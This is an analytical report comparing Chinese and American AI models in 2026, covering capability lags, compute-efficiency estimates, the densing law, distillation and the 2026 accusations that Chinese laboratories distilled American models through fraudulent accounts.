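CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its job includes assessing "adversary" AI. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* objected that two of the largest gaps for DeepSeek's V4 Pro came from CAISI's own private tests. The commenter thought DeepSeek had most likely tuned the model for public tests, but suspected that a Chinese government tester might reach the opposite conclusion.

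The objection is partly mistaken, because CAISI's later report describes one of the two tests, CTF-Archive, as public. CAISI also gave the models the same agent software and output limits, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI says it fixed its tests in advance, which would rule out dropping the ones that V4 Pro did well on. Its initial choice of subjects could still favour American developers, and cybersecurity is a natural priority for a US government tester. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench. However, Epoch AI is independent of the government, and its stricter estimate of six months is close to CAISI's range of six to eight. This agreement makes a large bias in CAISI's overall result unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the result in any one subject is unbiased.

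### Unreleased models and the gap looking forward

All these lags compare release dates, and the leading American laboratories do not always release their best models promptly. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the lag may therefore be too low. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 but did not announce the model until 7 April. scaling01 estimates that it scores about 161 on Epoch's scale, well above K3's 155.5 in July. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but scaling01 believes that safety testing takes longer in American laboratories and could add about a month to the true lag.

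Projecting when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview, as scaling01 did, gives a longer lag than looking back to when American models matched K3. The trend line for all Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. The trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone are steeper and reach that level in just under nine months.

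These forecasts depend on progress continuing in a straight line, which is a fragile assumption. The same article extended the Intelligence Index trends and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but within five months the gap on that index had grown sharply.

### The wider gap at the end of 2026

By 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the Intelligence Index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47, practically level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its release on 3 December made MiniMax the ninth developer to lead a major ranking of Chinese models.

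The gap between the best Chinese model and the leader grew from four points in January to 18, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the change because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index on 27 October. The new version raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave four complex agent tasks 55% of the total. Chinese models did poorly on some of the new material. In a test of independent research, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

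On the new version alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score rose by one point. This is better evidence that the gap widened, because the tests stayed the same, but it covers a very short period in which several American developers happened to release flagship models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, only slightly more than CAISI's figure for April.

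The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lag equals seven points, but at twice that pace it would equal 14. Huxiu argues that American progress is speeding up because AI now does more of the research. It reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model-development tasks under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. If American progress keeps speeding up, Chinese developers will have to improve faster just to stay six months behind.

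## How is performance compared at equal training compute?

A capability lag doesn't account for how much compute each model took to train. If a Chinese model is six months behind an American one but used a tenth of the training compute, its developer may still be more efficient. To compare efficiency, researchers estimate how much compute each model used and how much a reference developer would have needed to reach the same score. If the reference developer would have needed three times as much, the model has a compute factor of 3.

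### Estimating the training compute

When a developer publishes a model's number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives a good estimate of the training compute (C). Of the six operations per parameter for each token, two go into the prediction and four into the correction. The correction takes twice as many because the software uses the error to work out how each parameter should change and also passes the error back to the previous layer, and each of these steps takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

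DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula leaves out post-training and the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. These omissions seem to have been modest for DeepSeek's models of that time. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

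Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, instead of only the active ones, causes a much bigger error. It puts training compute at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and makes the model look less efficient by the same factor.

### From a score difference to a compute factor

Test scores tend to rise with compute along an S-shaped curve. The curve becomes a straight line if scores are converted to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)) for a score of y, and compute is measured in powers of ten. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a line to 809 models and found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.789.

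Suppose two developers use the same compute, and one model scores 50% and the other 60%. Their log-odds are 0 and 0.405. To catch up through extra compute alone, the first developer would need to multiply its compute by

10^(0.405 / 0.789) ≈ 3.3

The second developer therefore has a compute factor of 3.3 relative to the first. A ten-point gap between 85% and 95% would give a factor of 34, because the S-shaped curve is much flatter near the top. If the line were half as steep, each factor would be squared, and 3.3 would become about 11.

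A compute factor has two limits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that compute efficiency measures how much compute a developer needs to reach a given score, not the best score it could reach. The factor can also change with scale. The same paper cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some methods do harm at small scale and help only in large training runs. A developer's factor on small models may therefore poorly predict its factor on large ones.

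### Which developers get the most from their compute?

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether some companies have a "secret sauce", meaning methods or data that consistently get more out of the same compute. Their models date from October 2022 to March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correction for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

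The period effect covers progress that all developers share, and has one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect covers what is specific to one developer, its "secret sauce", and the remainder covers what is specific to one model. The study estimates separate effects for ten well-known developers and for groups of smaller ones, and measures them all against a baseline group of small developers.

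Dividing a developer effect by 0.789 and raising ten to that power gives the compute factor. For Alibaba's Qwen team:

10^(0.667 / 0.789) ≈ 7.0

A small developer would therefore have needed about seven times Alibaba's compute to reach the same score. The ranges in the table extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each effect, with the slope fixed at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
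|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
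| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 | 41 to 92 |

The three Chinese developers are spread across the table, which shows no general Chinese advantage. DeepSeek, the company best known for efficiency, ranks last.

Nvidia and Microsoft may owe part of their lead to teacher models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of these models as "secret sauce", and the formula leaves out the compute used to train them.

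Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, while the developer explains only 14%. Another 47% is specific to individual models. Among models from the ten named developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

### Why the ranking is fragile

DeepSeek's range of 0.6 to 8 means it could have been less efficient than a typical small developer or more efficient than Alibaba. The results for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are so uncertain that they are almost uninformative. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because Mertens and colleagues calculated the errors by treating each developer as one independent group, so each developer effect is estimated from a single group.

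The slope is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.192. Shifting it by one standard error, with everything else fixed, would change Microsoft's factor from 61 to either 27 or about 230.

Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. Among the ten named developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period. Alibaba's average advantage over DeepSeek is only threefold, so it could easily depend on which of their models were in the data.

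Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on smaller samples. The table converts their results into DeepSeek's efficiency relative to two rivals. A figure above 1 means DeepSeek was more efficient than the rival.

| Sample | Models | Slope | DeepSeek relative to Meta | DeepSeek relative to Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Named developers | 122 | 0.885 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
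| Named developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 1.8 | – |
| Named developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

DeepSeek is half as efficient as Meta in the full sample but about seven times as efficient among large models. It is more efficient than Meta in each half of the 122 models but only level with Meta when the halves are combined, because the regression fits a different slope each time. The dash marks a coefficient for Qwen that looks like a misprint, because it is positive while all the others in its column are negative.

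The large-model result is more relevant to the frontier, but each half has only 61 models from up to ten developers. Some of DeepSeek's methods might work better at scale, which would fit the pattern, but this cannot be tested with this data.

DeepSeek's low rank may also come from the error described earlier. A note in the study's appendix gives V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6.3 × 10^25. This is 19 times the estimate from active parameters and very close to what the formula gives for all 671 billion. Mertens and colleagues do not explain the figure, but they probably used total parameters. If so, the study understates V3's efficiency about 18-fold. The effect on DeepSeek's average would depend on how many of its other models in the sample were mixtures of experts. Models that use all their parameters for every token, such as Qwen2.5-72B, would be unaffected.

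The study's baseline is also weak. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard of open models, where 770 entries share only 211 base models. For adapted versions of a base model, the study uses the base model's token count. The "small developers" may therefore include many people who adapted Llama or Qwen. If so, the study is partly comparing Meta and Alibaba with adapted versions of their own models.

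Mertens and colleagues used periods of up to a year, so a company releasing late in a period could get credit for general progress. When they used quarters or a continuous monthly trend instead, the developer effects were similar.

### Separating a developer's skill from shared progress

Any new model benefits from methods that were already widely known when its developer trained it. In the full sample, this shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But this estimate is as unstable as the ranking. The same calculation gives a factor of only 2.2 for the 122 models from named developers, and 51 for the larger half of those models.

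Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's index. They then related each model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises over a year, developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

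The difficulty is that compute and methods improved together, so a simple line through all the models would confuse the two. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. The average was k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

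e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability thus fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold, mostly because k is hard to determine. The first two Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no reason to exclude it.

Sixfold a year is also faster than older estimates for image recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

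At a rough rate of sixfold a year, shared progress gives every developer a gain as large as DeepSeek's 2.3-fold advantage in five or six months. A company could get the same advantage over a rival just by training its model half a year later.

DeepSeek's advantage also shrinks in the best-known comparison, between its R1 and OpenAI's o1, after accounting for shared progress over time. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times its figure for R1, and voters on Arena rated the two models almost equally in February 2025. But Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, seven months before DeepSeek-V3. Shared progress over seven months would account for about a threefold saving in compute. The remaining saving, roughly another threefold, would include the effects of DeepSeek's own methods, anything it learned from other companies' models,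 and errors in the estimates. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure speculative, and if it were three times too high, this remaining saving would disappear.

### What outsiders know about closed models

Comparisons with American developers are usually difficult because the leading ones rarely publish parameter or token counts. Anthropic gave outsiders a figure to check their estimates against in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

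The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that some models had used much less than 10^26 FLOPs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it cannot see their data.

In an earlier case from March 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick corrected an article after Anthropic explained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

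A revision by Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, shows how such errors arise. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first training of Claude Opus 4.x. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov changed several assumptions in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Two of them determine the result in the formula:

- Before: 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.
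- After: 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate falls by a factor of four although neither input changed by much more than a factor of two. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a smaller model needs fewer tokens, so an error in the parameter count enters the calculation twice. Nesov could not observe either number directly, and both had to be consistent with guesses about Anthropic's profit margins, how fully it used its chips and the number format it trained in.

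Overestimating an American model's training compute makes its Chinese rivals look more efficient by comparison. If the true figure is a quarter of the estimate, the Chinese developer's apparent advantage shrinks to a quarter of its size. Random errors in the estimates also flatten the fitted line between compute and scores, which inflates every compute factor. This could partly explain why the slope is so low among the larger models, including the closed American ones, in Mertens and colleagues' data.

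Anthropic's statement is also limited, because it gives an upper bound for "most" models and no figure for any single one. The strongest models could exceed that bound, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably do.

### How much of the frontier is due to compute?

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which is their most quoted result. They divided the score of the best model in each period among the terms of their equation. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

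This result would be unfavourable to China's developers, but it depends heavily on two uncertain compute figures. The first is for GPT-4.5, which the study puts at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and repeat the analysis without the website's estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. The second uncertain figure is V3's compute, which they seem to have overstated.

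The table shows how much of the improvement since Llama 2 70B comes from compute under different assumptions, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Best model of the last period | Assumed compute (FLOP) | Rise in log-odds | Part due to compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, study's figure | 4.0 × 10^27 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, a tenth of that | 4.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3, study's figure | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 81% |
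| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 26% |

The share can exceed 100% because GPT-4.5 scored worse than its supposed compute would predict. (For V3, the rise of 1.8 comes from the two models' scores, since the total printed in the study does not match its parts.)

For GPT-4.5, compute remains the main cause even if the estimate is ten times too high. For V3, compute is no longer the main cause once the parameter count is corrected. It then explains only about a quarter of the improvement, and shared progress explains somewhat more. The rest is equivalent to a sevenfold saving in compute relative to Llama 2 70B. This calculation is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the slope.

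Ho and colleagues' results also suggest a smaller role for compute. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the study's scale, and better methods and data alone would have provided about 0.3 units, slightly more than half. Their estimate covers many benchmarks and includes reasoning models, whereas Mertens and colleagues used a single exam and excluded reasoning models. Given the uncertainty in both studies, compute's share could plausibly be anywhere from under half to nearly all.

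The evidence that efficiency matters is clearer for models below the frontier. Among the named developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this fall.

### What can be said about the Chinese models of 2026?

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, two months after R1 was released, so they cover none of the models that have led the Chinese rankings since. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. It warned against inferring much about the best models from this, since the largest training runs do not always produce them. It thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro were probably inefficient for their size.

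The formula can at least set rough limits for individual models. Kimi K3 has an estimated 50 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on twice as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, pre-training would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have required more than 330 trillion tokens, so K3's pre-training was almost certainly well below it. But the ceiling is only an upper limit, and we can't calculate a compute factor between the two companies without a figure for a particular Claude model.

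Post-training now makes the comparison harder still. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that training a model to reason yields much more capability per operation than pre-training does. For o1, this stage probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Anthropic's data are consistent with this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to Radar Digital, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

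A single total for training compute doesn't show how the developer divided it between pre-training and post-training. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the formula gives the same figure for both when applied to pre-training alone. A comparison using that figure would attribute the whole difference in their performance to efficiency, even though part of it came from extra compute in post-training. A fair comparison between two developers would need each one's compute for both stages.

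## How do training data and distillation change the comparison?

Training compute is an incomplete measure of what a developer put into a model, because the same compute can go toward more parameters or more text. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D relates compute (C) only to the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). GLM-130B, from 2022, was trained on about three tokens per parameter, compared with 400 per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3. At V3's ratio, GLM-130B's compute would have trained a model with only 11 billion parameters on 11 times as much text.

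Tokens also differ in quality and origin. A developer can filter web pages more carefully, have a model write new text, or train on the answers of a rival's model. The compute formula counts all of these tokens equally.

### What a fixed data budget would mean

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind split a model's loss, its error in predicting text, into one part that depends on the number of parameters and another that depends on the number of tokens. Leaving out a constant for the part of text that no model can predict, the formula is:

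L = a / N^α + b / D^β

Researchers find a, b, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. The first term is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from it having seen too little text. Enlarging the model reduces only the first term, so with a fixed number of tokens the loss cannot fall below b / D^β, however much compute the developer uses.

Data efficiency would mean reaching a lower loss with the same N and the same D. Better text or better methods would appear as a smaller b. Suppose β is 0.3 and one developer's b is 20% below that of a reference developer. To match it at the same model size, the reference developer would have to multiply its tokens by

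(1 / 0.8)^(1 / 0.3) ≈ 2.1

This "data factor" of 2.1 is the counterpart of the compute factor. It is meaningful only if the two models are the same size. Otherwise, the developer with the larger model looks more data-efficient just because it used more compute on each token. Matching sizes is hard with mixture-of-experts models, because it isn't obvious whether a rival should match the number of active parameters or the total, since all the parameters can store knowledge.

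### Capability per parameter: the "densing law"

A group from Tsinghua and its spin-out ModelBest proposed dividing capability by parameters instead. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score. To estimate it, the group trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted the loss formula to them. It then used stronger existing models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to test scores. By working backwards through the curve and the formula, the group converts a score into a parameter count, assuming the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens. ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model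 with roughly 12 billion parameters.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available grew exponentially:

ln(maximum density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

The doubling time is ln(2) / 0.0073, or about 95 days. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a slower, sixfold yearly fall in compute. One would expect this difference if developers were partly replacing parameters with tokens.

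That replacement is the main objection to the law as a measure of efficiency. Density counts parameters but not tokens, so a developer can raise it by training a small model on far more text. For example, let both exponents in the loss formula be 0.3, and let the data term be half as large as the parameter term at 1 trillion tokens. A model identical to the reference, but trained on 15 trillion tokens, would then have a density of

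(1 + 0.5 × 15^−0.3 − 0.5)^(−1 / 0.3) ≈ 3.0

This density equals the highest in the 2024 study, but the developer would have reached it by using 15 times as much compute, not a better method. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Synthetic text and leaked test questions also complicate the comparison. A small model can learn from text written by a larger model, but the calculation of its density leaves out the larger model. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many base models have seen instruction data during pre-training, which can contaminate the tests.

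The gains also depend on what the tests measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released from September 2023 to June 2026. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than two, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's claim that this falsifies the law is too strong, because the law describes the densest models on other tests, while this result describes the average model on recall. But the result suggests that a small model with a high density may still answer far fewer factual questions correctly than a large one.

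Density still helps predict what a model will cost to run, since every parameter takes up memory on the user's phone or server. It is little help in ranking China's leading developers, because MiniCPM is the only Chinese series the 2024 paper lists for evaluation, and its maker, ModelBest, helped devise the measure.

### Why distillation hides a cost

Distillation in the strict sense trains a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished text, so most discussion of Chinese laboratories concerns training on that text. In either case, the student benefits from the teacher's compute, which is not counted in the student's own total.

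DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented teacher. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek distilled it with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass over this text by a student with 32 billion parameters takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about one five-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for R1. It excludes the pre-training of the student model, which Alibaba had done.

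No share of the teacher's compute is obviously the correct one to add to the student's total. Adding all of it would be unfair to the student's developer, because the same teacher serves paying customers and can train other students, but leaving it out makes distillation look like a discovery of better methods. The Washington think tank CNAS (June 2026) points out that when a Chinese developer distils an American model, American data centres generate the training text, which leaves the developer's own chips free for other work. Other Chinese developers can then distil from the improved model.

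American developers distil too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The same company then trains both teacher and student, so its total compute budget covers both, even if the small model's training compute excludes the teacher's. American developers also build on Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines used the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model, and that Cursor built its Composer 2 on K2.5.

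### How much does distillation save?

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and for four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after training on R1's outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
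| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only about 70% as high on the other two tests. The smallest student scored little above 25% on GPQA Diamond, which is the expected score from guessing among four options. These scores alone do not measure the effect of distillation, because the Qwen models could already solve some of the problems.

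Epoch AI therefore compared the amounts of pre-training compute needed to reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Because relying on a single test could mislead, Epoch AI also looked for models that kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Other parts of the training also helped, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

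From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably less than tenfold. The tenfold mark matters because Epoch AI estimates that the compute gap between leading American developers and many of their Chinese rivals is about that large. The estimate of distillation's savings is rough because distillation saved tokens for Olmo 3 and parameters for the mini models, and neither converts neatly into compute.

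Distillation also fails fairly often. Xiao and colleagues compared smaller models from Meta, Google and Nvidia with the larger models they were compressed or distilled from. Only Google's Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the larger model it came from. Xiao and colleagues suspect the developers trained the other small models too little. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts, and that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

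### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused named Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

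Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world rather than on a particular Chinese laboratory.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude responses in a letter to two US senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the count as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extends the accusations to seven laboratories and gives counts for five. The daily averages in the table are the counts divided by the number of days.

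| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two are MiniMax and the image-recognition company SenseTime. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate is more than three times Moonshot's, so the totals can't be used to rank the companies.

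Also in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

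Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who was using the accounts. It said in February that it had matched internet addresses, account details and server infrastructure, and that some details fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. But these claims are Anthropic's summaries of its own logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it used the February accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

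China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point is true, but it does not address the accusation about fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June.

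According to *Moonshot AI Denies Distillation Rumors for 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Model*, an unsigned summary from 0dev, Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation and said that the model had an original architecture. An original architecture would not rule out distillation, because a developer can train any architecture on another model's outputs.

All eight companies that Anthropic or the agencies named are private laboratories. State-linked institutes may still benefit indirectly, since some build models from these companies' open weights.

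### What would show the size of the effect?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned. Epoch AI assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange when it estimated how much data MiniMax collected. On that assumption, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges contained 4 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Alibaba's contained about 1.5 trillion. With 1,000 tokens per exchange, both figures would be a tenth as large. Not all the exchanges became training examples, either. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, while Z.ai used Claude partly to grade and clean data.

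Anthropic said its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but gave no figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

The best evidence would come from post-training two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one with the teacher's outputs and one without, and then testing both on unpublished tasks. To apply the result to a real model such as Kimi K3, outsiders would also need to know how many of the teacher's tokens Moonshot used and at which stage of training.

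Without such data, observers have drawn inferences from K3's strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, but the same weaknesses would appear if Moonshot had concentrated on programming and agents. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said the same month that distillation could not explain K3's performance, Flanders-China reported.

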